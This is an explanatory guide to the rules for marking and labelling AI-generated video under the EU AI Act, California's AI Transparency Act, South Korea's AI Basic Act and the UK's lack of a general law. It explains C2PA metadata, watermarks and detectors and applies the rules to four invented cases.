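# Labelling rules for AI-generated video in the EU, UK, South Korea and the United States

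## How AI video is made, marked and labelled

AI-generated video is moving image, usually with sound, that a computer model produces from a written description, a still picture or existing footage. The best of it can pass for camera footage, and several governments have responded by requiring companies that offer the tools, and some of the people who use them, to disclose that the output is synthetic. Disclosures are either signals in the file that only software can read or notices that a viewer can see or hear, such as a caption or a logo in the corner. Such rules took effect during 2026 in the European Union, South Korea and California. The United Kingdom has no general law on the subject.

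### From prompt to viewer

Suppose a small travel agency in Lisbon wants a ten-second clip of a fisherman recommending his harbour town to visitors. An employee types a description into a video service. The service runs a model, a neural network that its maker trained on a large body of footage. The model turns the description into a sequence of frames and, in many current products, a matching soundtrack. The service saves the result as a file, commonly an MP4. The agency trims the clip, adds music and posts it on a social platform. The platform re-encodes it in several sizes, and viewers watch one of those copies on their phones. Some save it and pass it on through a messaging app, which may well compress it again.

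Very little law applies to the model itself. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act, the Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, covers AI systems, meaning finished products that people can use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation of Article 50, leave models outside its scope but encourage their makers to build marking in anyway. The practical reason is that a watermark produced inside the model ends up in the output of every service that runs on it. According to the Commission, model makers may also sign the EU's voluntary code on marking, although the legal duty falls only on providers of systems.

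Most of the duties fall on the service that generates the video, which makes sense because it handles every file first. The EU's AI Act requires the *provider* to mark the output and make the marks detectable. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. California's AI Transparency Act also applies to the service, but only to a *covered provider*, meaning the maker of a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. South Korea's AI Basic Act binds *AI business operators*, a wider class that includes businesses that develop AI and businesses that offer products or services using it.

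Under the AI Act, the travel agency is a *deployer*, someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The agency must label the clip if it is a deepfake. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that could pass as authentic, though each law defines it a little differently. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a clip of an invented fisherman can count, because the person shown need only resemble someone who could exist. A hobbyist who made the same clip for friends would not have to label it under EU law, but the provider of the generator would still have to mark the file. The European Commission gives the example of a deepfake on a personal Christmas card.

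A platform that only carries other people's clips is neither a provider nor a deployer on the Commission's reading, so Article 50 puts no duty on it, even though its re-encoding can destroy information that the provider added. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and the very largest have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. Viewers have no duties, and they are entitled to clear information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For marks, the Commission defines first exposure as the moment when a person decides to check a clip and opens the detection tool.

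### Marks and labels

A *mark* is a machine-readable signal, in a file or attached to it, showing that AI made or altered the content. People need a tool to see it. A *label* is a notice that a viewer can see or hear unaided. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, has one section on marks for providers and another on labels for deployers. In California law, marks are called latent disclosures and labels are called manifest disclosures.

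Marks and labels cannot replace each other. Viewers learn nothing from a mark in a video file unless a platform reads it and displays a notice. A label informs viewers immediately, but it is of little use to software, and anyone with an editing program can crop it out. A video can carry one without the other. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content while leaving the invisible one in place, as Bonk reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (2026).

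"Watermark" is the word most likely to confuse. Engineers use it for a hidden pattern in the pixels or sound, which is a mark, while most other people think of a logo over the picture, which is a label. It is safest to use "watermark" for the hidden pattern and "visible watermark" for the logo.

### Signed provenance metadata

Metadata is information stored in a video file alongside the picture and sound. Ordinary metadata is easy to edit, so a simple "made with AI" field is unreliable. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main open standard for more reliable metadata, which users see under the name Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the specification describes how it works (C2PA, 2026).

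When the video service finishes the fisherman clip, its software writes a set of statements, or *assertions*, about how the file was made. In a standard credential, one of these must be a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's data that changes if even one bit of the data does. The software lists all the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature form a *manifest*, which the software embeds in the MP4. A manifest cannot contain a hash of itself, so the software leaves certain parts of the file out of the calculation and records which ones. For fragmented video, which is common in streaming, it adds hashing information for each fragment.

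The signer should also obtain a time-stamp from an independent authority, so that somebody checking the clip years later can establish that the signature existed while the signer's certificate was valid. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it.

To check the clip, a program verifies the signature and the certificate behind it, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. If everything matches, the holder of that certificate made these statements and the protected parts of the file have not changed since. C2PA explicitly makes no judgement about whether the statements are true, so how far to believe them depends on how far one trusts the signer. The standard also separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those that the software only gathered, such as details a person typed in.

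C2PA marking is weakest once a video is shared, copied or edited. The hash matches only one exact file, so a platform that re-encodes a clip breaks the match even if it keeps the manifest. Often the manifest is lost altogether. A screen recording is a new file without one, and a program that does not support the standard may discard it on saving. Editing software that supports C2PA can list the original clip as an "ingredient" of the new one, carry over the old manifest and sign a new one, so that a trimmed version with added music can still show its AI origin.

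Signatories to the EU Code must attach metadata with a digital signature and, if the system has access to the time, a timestamp. The drafters did not name a standard, but IPTC, a body that maintains metadata standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description.

### Watermarks in the frames and in the soundtrack

A watermark is part of the content itself. The provider's software alters the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for that pattern later. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a prominent example, SynthID, a family of Google DeepMind systems that covers images, video, audio and text. In a soundtrack, SynthID hides the signal among the frequency components. A provider can add a watermark after generation or have the model produce it during generation, and the European Commission's Code allows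 for both.

The European Commission reads the rules as requiring providers to mark both the picture and the audio of a clip with sound. Users often separate the two. The travel agency may mute the fisherman in its clip and add music, or someone may reuse his voice in a radio advert. According to a Mondaq commentary on the draft Code, if each component has compatible signals, a checker can still detect AI involvement after someone alters or replaces one component.

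A positive watermark reading indicates that a system using that watermark generated or edited all or part of the content. A genuine holiday video from which AI has erased one passer-by can give the same reading as a wholly synthetic scene. Some watermarks also hold a reference to a record stored elsewhere. If a platform has stripped the metadata manifest from a clip but a copy survives in a repository, a checker can use the watermark to find that copy. C2PA calls a credential with this kind of backup "durable".

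Designers build watermarks to survive ordinary handling, which is their main advantage over metadata. Compression, noise and filters weaken the pattern by changing the values of pixels without moving them. Cropping, mirroring, rescaling or changing the speed of a clip moves its pixels or frames, so a detector may look for the pattern in the wrong place unless it can work out the shift. Engineers also worry about the "analogue hole", in which somebody films a screen with a phone, turning the picture into light and then back into data. Signatories to the European Commission's Code have to design watermarks to withstand all of this as far as is technically feasible, but how well a given watermark holds up has to be tested. Attackers may also try to erase a watermark from a synthetic clip or copy one onto genuine footage.

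### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also keep a record of the videos it generates without altering the files. A *fingerprint*, or perceptual hash, is a compact description of a clip's images and sound. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it is meant to change only slightly when the clip does, so that a search can find near-duplicates. A *log* stores the outputs themselves, or a note of each one, for the provider to look up on request. The provider can compare a clip of unknown origin with either kind of record, and a close match suggests that its system made the original.

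Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, so platforms have nothing to strip out. Heavy edits can still change a clip so much that it no longer matches its stored fingerprint, and two unrelated clips may occasionally match because fingerprints are not unique. A larger weakness is that the method works only while the provider keeps the database and answers queries. It fails for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the maker never sees the output.

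Such records also pose a privacy risk. Signatories to the European Commission's Code who keep them must limit them to the output, delete them once they have served their purpose, and give users control over what is recorded. The Code creates no general duty to store prompts. It treats fingerprints and logs as optional additions to metadata and watermarks, and as insufficient on their own.

### Visible watermarks and other labels

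A visible watermark is a label that the provider draws into the frames. The law firm RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026) lists other options, including text overlays, captions, badges in an app's interface and audio notices. Whether a label survives depends mostly on where it sits. A logo in the frames is part of the picture, so it survives compression, downloading and screen recording, but someone can crop it out or cover it. A badge in the platform's interface disappears when a viewer saves the clip and sends it elsewhere. A spoken notice in the opening seconds is lost if someone trims the start of the video.

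A label on its own is weak evidence. It has no cryptographic protection, and RPC lists removal and spoofing among the practical problems. Anyone can paste an "AI-generated" caption over real footage to discredit it. The "cr" symbol for Content Credentials is a partial exception because it links to the clip's provenance details.

### Detection tools

A detection tool checks whether a video carries a mark. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a provider that marks its output but offers no means of detecting the marks has not complied. Anyone can write a checker for C2PA metadata because the specification is public, whereas a watermark generally needs its own matching detector.

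The public can now use Google's SynthID Detector to check files for AI watermarks. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced it in October 2026 as a standalone platform for recognising content from Google's AI and from industry partners' tools. Users sign in and upload a file, which must be MP4, MOV or WEBM for video, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The site reports whether it detected a watermark and, in a video, flags the segments that contain one. It recognises only watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google states on the front page that it is "not a general AI detector". Heavy compression makes it less accurate, so Google recommends uploading the best copy available. In very rare cases, it reports a watermark where there is none. Google's terms also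 forbid bulk checking by software, so platforms cannot use the public site to screen their uploads.

Someone checking a clip of unknown origin may therefore have to try one company's tool after another. IPTC describes fact-checkers doing this with images, uploading them by hand to each provider's system. Signatories to the EU Code have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way to access detectors, such as a public marker in the file that directs a checker to the right one.

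Forensic detectors look for statistical traces left by the generation process, so they don't need a mark. When the European Commission published the Code, its drafters did not consider these detectors mature enough to meet the legal standard. Signatories who offer one may restrict the results to verified experts.

### What a missing mark means

A "no watermark detected" result does not prove that a clip is real. The clip may come from a model whose maker adds no marks, or it may have been made before the maker began adding them. A platform may have removed the metadata, or repeated edits may have degraded the watermark. The person checking may also have used the wrong company's tool. Rijo reports that Google concedes a negative result does not entirely rule out AI. Genuine footage often has no mark either. A camera that supports C2PA can sign what it records, but the standard is opt-in.

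The absence of a mark is some evidence that a clip is authentic, but it is far from proof. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, 200 of them synthetic, and its tools find marks in half of the synthetic clips and in none of the others. Of the 900 unmarked clips, 100 are synthetic, so the chance that an unmarked clip is synthetic has fallen only from 20 per cent to about 11. The evidence is probably weaker still for the clips that a newsroom most needs to catch, because people who set out to deceive have the most reason to choose a model that adds no marks or to strip them out. To establish that a video is authentic, a newsroom needs other evidence, such as a valid credential from the camera that shot it or a reporter's confirmation of who filmed it and where.

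### Main instruments and start dates

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for the EU's labelling rules, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. RPC found no legal requirement to label AI content in the UK as of March 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Who has duties | Start date |
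|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50 | Providers (marks and detection); deployers (labels on deepfakes) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | AI business operators | 22 January 2026 |
| United States (California) | AI Transparency Act | Covered providers | 2 August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No general labelling law | Nobody under a general rule | None |

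## Deciding which rules apply to a video service

Whether a labelling law applies to a company depends on what it offers, what role that gives it in law, and whether its service or its videos reach the territory. A lawyer would ask those questions in roughly that order, then check whether an exclusion or a start date changes the answer. The results differ a good deal from place to place, so it helps to take the same four invented cases through each law:

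- The app. A company in Manchester runs a phone app that turns typed descriptions into video. It built the model itself and launched the app in 2025. The app has 3 million monthly users, spread across all four jurisdictions.
- The laboratory. A non-profit in Zurich publishes the weights of a video model, meaning the numbers that the model learned in training, for anyone to download free of charge. It offers no app or website for generating video.
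- The studio. A company in Madrid takes the laboratory's weights and trains the model further on its own footage, which engineers call fine-tuning. Since October 2026 it has sold the result online as a subscription service under its own brand.
- The private person. A retired teacher in Dublin uses the app to make a realistic clip of the town's mayor falling off a bicycle, and posts it on a personal social media account.

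### The EU: is there a system?

The laboratory has no duty to mark anything under Article 50 of the AI Act, because the article covers systems and not models. Its weights cannot produce a video until somebody adds software to run them. The European Commission excludes free and open-source components, including models, data and tools, from Article 50 unless they are themselves an AI system. If the AI Act classed the laboratory's model as posing systemic risk, marking might still form part of the risk reduction that the Act separately requires of the maker.

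The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from most of its rules, but not from Article 50. If the laboratory opened a demonstration page where visitors could type prompts, it would be offering a system and would have to mark the output, even if it charged nothing. The same applies to a volunteer who bundles the weights with a simple interface and gives the program away. It is less clear how much sample code the laboratory could publish alongside the weights. The Commission's exclusion covers only components that do not constitute a system "in part or in whole", and the Commission gives no example of where that line falls.

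### The EU: provider, deployer or neither?

A company that offers a system under its own name is the provider, even if the system is free or sold only to professionals. A business that builds a generator only for its own staff is also a provider, because it puts the system into service for its own use.

The app's maker and the studio are both providers. In the European Commission's example, a company modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of a new system, and the original provider stays responsible for the original one. The studio, by contrast, started from bare weights, and nobody before it in the chain had any duty under Article 50. If the laboratory built no watermark into the model, the studio has to supply the marking itself or buy it from a supplier. The studio's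 customers don't become providers by using the service unchanged in their own work.

Those customers may be deployers, who must label deepfakes. A customer is a deployer if it uses the system under its own authority, which the Commission takes to mean that it is responsible for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. It does not need technical control. An advertising agency that generates a fake celebrity endorsement is a deployer, but the individual designers who follow its instructions are not. The agency is still a deployer if it hands the work to a freelancer. A client that commissions the advert is not a deployer, provided that it leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. A client that asks for an AI-generated celebrity would find it harder to argue that it is not a deployer.

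One company can be both a provider and a deployer. If the studio makes a deepfake advert with its own generator, it has a provider's duty to mark the file and a deployer's duty to label the advert. A social platform can also become a provider by building a video generator into its service, but adding labels to other people's clips does not make it a deployer.

### The EU: territory, exclusions and dates

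Being outside the Union does not exempt the Manchester company from the AI Act. The Act applies to any provider that places a system on the Union market, and to a provider based elsewhere if people use the system's output in the Union. The European Commission reads the second condition more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover almost every video generator in the world because clips are shared across borders. In the Commission's view, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use further down the line should not by itself bring in a foreign provider that has not offered its system in the Union. On that reading, if the app had been available only in Britain and a user's clip had turned up in a French group chat, the company would have no obligations under Article 50, although market surveillance authorities could still treat the clip itself as non-compliant.

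The Commission is stricter with deployers outside the Union. They have to label a deepfake if they foresee that people in the Union will see it, and posting it on the globally accessible internet counts as foreseeing this. An agency in Texas that puts a deepfake advert on an open website therefore has to label it, even if it intended the advert only for Texan customers. This exposes many foreign deployers to legal action, though European authorities seem unlikely to pursue many of them.

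One of the two exclusions that matter for video is for research. It covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output, and it separately covers work on a system before release. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and it ends once the developer also uses the system for something else. A university that tests whether volunteers can spot synthetic clips does not have to mark them, but it would have to if it then let the public use the same generator.

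The retired teacher falls under the personal-use exclusion, since the Commission's examples include deepfakes that somebody spreads on social media in a personal capacity. The size of the audience does not matter. Anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity is acting professionally, as is anyone posting in the course of a business, trade or freelance occupation. The teacher would therefore lose the exclusion if the clips began to earn a steady advertising income, although the Commission sets no figure for how regular the income has to be.

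The app's maker must mark the clip of the mayor, whatever the teacher's position. The marking duty does not apply to routine editing or to certain kinds of output.

The start date is the last thing to check. The app was on the market before 2 August 2026, so its maker had until 2 December to add marks and detection. The studio launched later and had to comply from its first day. The age of the laboratory's model probably does not help the studio, because fine-tuning the model made the studio the provider of a new system. The grace period did not cover deployers, who have had to label deepfakes since 2 August. Nobody has to mark or label clips generated before that date.

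### California: public access, with no minimum size

The threshold of one million monthly users described earlier no longer applies. California's AI Transparency Act included it when the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but SB 1000 removed it as soon as the governor signed the bill on 30 September. Under the new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a covered provider is a person that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state. Summer guides such as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) are therefore out of date on this point, although the firm warned that SB 1000 might abolish the threshold.

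The app's maker was a covered provider under both versions. The change determines whether the Act covers the studio, because a new service with a few thousand subscribers would have fallen outside the original version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for the June hearing, records a Senate vote of 33 to 1 and no registered opposition. One campaign group welcomed the change because it made all creators of generative systems responsible for attaching provenance information.

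The Act's territorial test is simpler than the EU's. The definition covers systems that the public can use in California, wherever the maker is based, so the Act can apply to both the Manchester and Madrid companies if Californians can sign up. A company that wants to stay outside the Act has to keep its service out of the state.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, asked legislators for a clear exemption for business-to-business services, arguing that a provider cannot know or control what its customers' customers generate, but the enacted text contains no such exemption. A studio that dealt only with a handful of clients under individually negotiated contracts could argue that its system was not "publicly accessible", a phrase the Act does not define. The Madrid studio cannot make this argument because anybody with a credit card can subscribe.

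The definition has no separate provision for fine-tuning, but "otherwise produces" looks broad enough to include a company that retrains someone else's model and sells the result. If the studio had licensed the model from another covered provider, California's rules on licensees would also apply.

The laboratory is in a worse position in California than in the EU. California defines a generative AI system as an artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content, with no distinction between a model and a finished product. Elsewhere in the Act, a hosting platform is a site that offers a system's source code or model weights for download, which suggests that the legislature regards publishing weights as one way of making a system available. On that reading, the laboratory became a covered provider on 30 September if people in California can download its files. Under the old threshold,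 it could have questioned how to count a file's monthly users. The opposite reading is possible, because a provider of bare weights has no service in which to put a disclosure and the duty extends only to what is technically feasible, but the laboratory would be unwise to rely on it. Under either reading, from 1 January 2027 the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* prohibits the sites that host the laboratory's weights from knowingly offering systems that place no disclosures.

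SB 1000 also narrowed the exclusion for entertainment. The original Act excluded any product that provided exclusively non-user-generated video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that the exclusion now covers only video games. "Non-user-generated" limits it to material that the company itself supplies, so it covers a game with fixed AI-made scenes but not one that lets players generate their own clips. It applies to none of the four cases, because users make the videos in all of them. Systems designed primarily as assistive technology for people with disabilities, such as a synthetic voice for someone who cannot speak, are exempt until 1 January 2029.

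The Act has no equivalent of the EU's deployer, so neither a person in Los Angeles who made the clip of the mayor nor an advertising agency there would have to label their videos under it. Other laws may apply to them. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks and updated laws on deepfake impersonation among the measures signed on the same day as SB 1000.

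### South Korea: operators and users

South Korea's AI Basic Act places its duties on AI business operators, a term that covers any entity engaged in business related to the AI industry, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Act divides these operators into businesses that develop AI and businesses that build on another company's AI. In *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter on the Act and the content industry, the law firm Shin & Kim gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of the first kind and says that Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models, may belong to the second. Another law firm, Cooley, warns that these categories do not correspond to the EU's providers and deployers.

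The mismatch matters most for companies that make videos with somebody else's tool. Under the Korean Act, a person who receives an AI product or service is a user, and users have no duties. Shin & Kim count a business that only uses AI output in its own content as a user, and give OpenAI's Sora video generator as the example. A production company in Seoul that makes a realistic advert with the Manchester app is therefore a user, whereas a company doing the same in Paris is a deployer and has to label the result. The retired teacher would also be a user. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, reports that the rules don't cover individuals who post AI content on personal social media.

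When several businesses come between a model and its users, the one that ultimately delivers the service to those users has the transparency duty. In Bizhankook's example, the duty falls on company B, which builds a service that connects to company A's model through an API. The studio therefore has the duty whichever kind of operator it is, and so does the app's maker, which does everything itself.

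The laboratory is harder to classify. It develops and provides AI, so it may well be an operator, if a non-profit that gives its work away is engaged in a business. But it delivers no service to anyone, so under the delivery test it has no label to apply. Against this, one could argue that a downloadable model is itself an AI product and everyone who downloads it is a user. While the government was drafting the detailed rules, the trade association CCIA (2025) complained that the term for AI businesses was excessively broad and inconsistently applied, and asked for separate duties for developers and for companies that build AI into their services. The science ministry has since issued guidelines that clarify a good deal, but they are not legally binding.

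The Act reaches foreign companies whose systems affect users or the market in South Korea. Some of them must also appoint a domestic representative to deal with the authorities. This is a separate question from whether the Act applies, and a small foreign operator can owe labels without needing a representative. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance from the US government for exporters, the requirement concerns operators with no address or office in the country that meet any one of these thresholds:

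- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

A company of any size may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to suspend or correct something.

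The app's 3 million monthly users are a worldwide figure, and if 60,000 people a day open it in South Korea, it is far below the user threshold. But if it earned $20 million from subscriptions in 2025, it needs a representative, even if very little of that money came from Koreans. That is three times the threshold for AI revenue, which as published is not limited to sales in South Korea. BSA, a trade association for software companies, had objected to the use of global revenue in the draft rules and asked the government to count only revenue from users in the country. The studio sold nothing before October 2026, so it needs no representative this year. It should check again in January, when the threshold will apply to its 2026 revenue.

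### The United Kingdom: no equivalent test

The United Kingdom has no test of this kind because it has no general labelling duty. None of the four has to mark or label a video under a general British rule, whatever its size or role. This makes little practical difference to the Manchester company, which has customers in the other three jurisdictions and owes duties in each of them. It would benefit only if it restricted its service to British users.

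### Who has no duty

| Case | European Union | California | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App with 3 million monthly users | Provider | Covered provider | AI business operator; needs a representative | No general duty |
| Laboratory releasing only weights | No duty under Article 50 | Probably a covered provider | Possibly an operator, but probably no label to apply | No general duty |
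| Studio selling a fine-tuned model | Provider; also a deployer when it publishes its own deepfakes | Covered provider | AI business operator; no representative yet | No general duty |
| Private person posting a realistic clip | No duty | No duty under the AI Transparency Act | User, no duty | No general duty |

The widest gap in the rules appears when a private person runs a laboratory's model directly. If the retired teacher downloads the weights and runs them on a home computer, no company generates or marks the clip. The laboratory has released only a component, the teacher is acting in a purely personal capacity, and the platform that carries the clip is neither provider nor deployer. A realistic video of a real mayor can then reach a large audience without a mark or a label, and on the ordinary reading of Article 50 nobody has broken it. One could argue that the teacher has become a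 provider by assembling a system and putting it into service, since the personal-use exclusion covers only a deployer's obligations. But the European Commission's examples of in-house providers are companies and public authorities, and an authority seems unlikely to inspect a private computer.

The EU also assigns the marking duty rather oddly. A well-funded laboratory that publishes a powerful model has no such duty, while a volunteer who builds a free program around it becomes a provider with the full duty, despite probably being the person least able to build a watermark that lasts. California's law comes closer to closing this gap because it appears to cover the laboratory directly and will soon put pressure on download sites, but anyone who already has a copy of the weights can keep using the model.

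Professional users are the other large group with no labelling duty, except in the EU. The AI Transparency Act and the AI Basic Act do not require an advertising agency in Los Angeles or Seoul to label a deepfake it publishes, so viewers there depend on whatever marking the tool's maker put into the file. If the agency posts the advert on the open internet, EU law may still require a label.

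## Embedding machine-readable marks to the EU standard

As providers, the maker of the Manchester app and the studio in Madrid have to comply with Article 50(2) of the AI Act. They must ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", and their technical solutions must, within certain limits, be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The article does not specify which technology to use. Providers turn to the European Commission's Guidelines and Code of Practice for practical detail.

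### Marking and detectability

Marking and detectability are separate duties, and neither achieves much without the other. If the Manchester company put an excellent watermark in every clip but kept the detector for its own engineers, a journalist checking the clip of the mayor would learn nothing from the watermark. The European Commission therefore expects providers to offer a way to detect every kind of mark they use.

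The detection tool must be available to anyone who may come across the content, and must show its result in a form people can read. The Commission would like detectors to follow a public industry standard and run on the user's own device, even inside an isolated network. Watermarks have no such standard yet, so for now a provider may use its own detector or someone else's. The Commission wants this allowance to end once a common detector emerges. A studio that buys both the watermark and the detector from a supplier remains responsible for whether they work.

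### Edits that need no mark

Article 50(2) covers footage that AI has generated or altered, including clips that mix AI material with human work. But the Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. A third exemption covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The first two exemptions depend on what the tool did to a particular clip. If an app can both steady shaky phone footage and generate new scenes, only the new scenes need a mark.

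The European Commission gives long lists of examples. Those most relevant to video are:

| Kind of change | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | Limited stabilisation, sharpening, noise reduction, minor colour correction | Extreme lightening, darkening or colour changes that alter the message |
| Framing and speed | Rescaling, minor cropping, minor changes of playback speed, filling in pixels to fit another aspect ratio | Composite clips that change how people or events appear |
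| People | Blurring or pixelating faces | Face replacement, substantial facial modification, altered body shape or skin colour |
| Objects and backgrounds | Deleting or obscuring a background visible in the original | Adding, removing or replacing objects or people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Sound | Noise removal, equalisation | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |
| New footage | Automatic transition clips | Realistic video of events that did not happen |

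Some of these examples fit badly with the Commission's own definition of standard editing, which is preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Transition clips and pixel filling both add images that no camera recorded. Converting a vertical phone clip to widescreen without cropping it means inventing about two-thirds of the frame. Few people would object to exempting an edit that fills that space with empty pavement, but adding a cheering crowd changes the meaning of the clip, and the provider should mark it.

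Erasing a passer-by from a holiday video is another uncertain case. Removing a person needs a mark only if it changes the meaning and substance of the content, and a tool cannot easily detect whether it does. The rule for dubbing is clearer. AI translation of a text is exempt, but if a tool makes a speaker appear to deliver the translation in their own voice, its provider has to mark the result because the tool is synthesising a specific person's speech.

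A cautious provider might mark everything. This would avoid a breach but disadvantage people with genuine footage, because a detector would flag a news clip even if its owner had only steadied it. Recording the type of edit in the metadata would help. The European Commission's Code recommends this but does not require it.

### Film production and live video

When AI material for a film, animation, game or advert stays inside a closed production workflow, the European Commission places it outside Article 50(2) and asks for marks only on the final output. If an animation house generates 300 test shots and uses 12, nobody has to mark the other 288.

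This works well for a company with its own generator, which can add the marks at the last stage. It is harder to apply to a service such as the Madrid studio's, because the provider has to add the marks but usually cannot tell which download is final. A subscriber may save a clip for a film due next year or post it the same afternoon, so the safest course for the studio is to mark every download. It is also unclear who would have to restore metadata that ordinary editing software dropped from the finished film, since the film company is only a deployer.

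A second allowance covers content that a system generates in real time and the user consumes immediately, as in some video games and virtual reality applications. The Commission counts virtual and augmented reality as video. The provider may leave out the marks if:

- nobody records, stores or passes on the content;
- marking is not technically feasible;
- the people exposed to it know that AI generated or altered it, for instance from a notice covering the session.

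If the Manchester company added a live mode with a "save clip" button, it would have to mark the saved clips like any others. A face-swapping filter in a public livestream would also be unlikely to qualify, because the stream goes out to other people and many platforms keep a recording.

Some business applications need neither marks nor detection. Their output must be strictly technical and intended only for a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and safeguards must keep it from leaving those organisations. An AI-made animation that shows a factory's own engineers how to assemble a pump could qualify, but not if the manufacturer put it on its public website.

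### Pictures and soundtrack

The marking duty covers both the pictures and the sound of a clip, so in practice the provider needs a watermark in each. A service that uses one company's model for pictures and another's for voices should check that both suppliers mark their output. If the Madrid studio's watermark covers only the frames, the studio has to find another for the sound.

The European Commission's wording is a little too broad. It calls for marks on both the audio and the pictures of any video with synchronised audio, which would include a song that a subscriber recorded in a studio and uploaded to go with generated pictures. Anyone who later checked the song on its own would wrongly conclude that AI had made it. Elsewhere the Commission excludes output that merely reproduces existing content. The more sensible reading is that the provider watermarks the audio or the pictures only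 if AI generated or materially altered them, so a video with genuine pictures and a cloned voice would be marked only in the audio.

### The four tests and their limits

The marks and detectors must meet four criteria. The European Commission assesses the techniques together, so one can make up for another's weakness. The definitions below come from the Commission's Guidelines, and the last column shows what the Commission's Code adds for companies that sign it.

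| Test | Meaning | Under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects the provider's marks and lets people distinguish its AI content from other content | People can get at the results and understand them; no numerical measure |
| Reliable | It does so accurately in normal conditions, across the variety of content the system produces | Error rates on unaltered clips of different lengths, sizes and subjects |
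| Robust | It stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks | The same error rates after compression, cropping, filming off a screen and tampering |
| Interoperable | It works across different systems, companies and techniques | Established standards for metadata now; a common route to watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

A provider has to meet these tests only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission considers a solution feasible if currently available technology can deliver it within the kind of system concerned, whatever the individual company's resources. A two-person start-up that could buy a watermark is therefore not excused because it has no engineer who can build one. But no provider has to use a technique that is still in development.

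The state of the art means what the field accepts as good practice, which usually lags behind the newest research. A provider does not have to adopt a promising watermark that exists only in a recent conference paper. However, the Commission expects providers to update their systems as good practice changes.

The Commission accepts cost as a reason for not marking output where the expense would be out of proportion to a small gain in transparency. Its examples involve a low risk of deception, such as a navigation system that generates instructions inside a car. A publicly available service that makes realistic video of people carries a much higher risk, so cost would probably not excuse it from having a watermark, though it might reasonably influence which one the service chooses.

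### One layer or two

The European Commission's Guidelines and Code seem to differ on how many kinds of mark a video needs. The Guidelines let a provider use one technique or several, as long as the overall solution passes the four tests. Law firms nevertheless advise their clients to use at least two. Freshfields reads the Code as requiring two layers in practice, and Faegre Drinker (2026) describes multilayered marking as the general rule.

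The Guidelines describe what the law permits, while the law firms describe what current technology can achieve, so their positions are compatible. The Act sets a performance standard and does not fix the number of layers. According to DLA Piper (2026), when the Code came out, no single technique could satisfy all four requirements for content that might circulate online. For video, signed metadata alone would be weak on robustness because platforms often strip it, and a watermark alone would be weak on interoperability because it needs its own detector.

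The two-layer rule in the European Commission's Code applies only "so long as" no single technique can ensure compliance by itself. A signatory may later switch to an alternative, possibly a single technique, if it can prove to the authorities that the alternative performs at least as well on all four tests. It should use recognised benchmarks, or documented internal testing until such benchmarks exist.

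A company that has not signed the Code may legally use one layer today, but it would have to show that its solution passes the tests, even though independent experts concluded that no single technique did. Two layers are the sensible choice for almost any online video service. The Code accepts a single layer for closed physical products, such as car navigation systems, if technical measures stop the output from leaving the device.

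### The marks that signatories have to add

According to Slaughter and May, the European Commission's Code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommended ones and "may" for optional ones. For video, the two mandatory layers are digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

Signatories must record in the metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content. They must also protect their private signing keys, since anyone who stole one could issue false statements in the company's name. The Code makes an exception where a key cannot be handled securely. This may be the case for a program that runs entirely on a customer's computer, because a determined user could extract the key.

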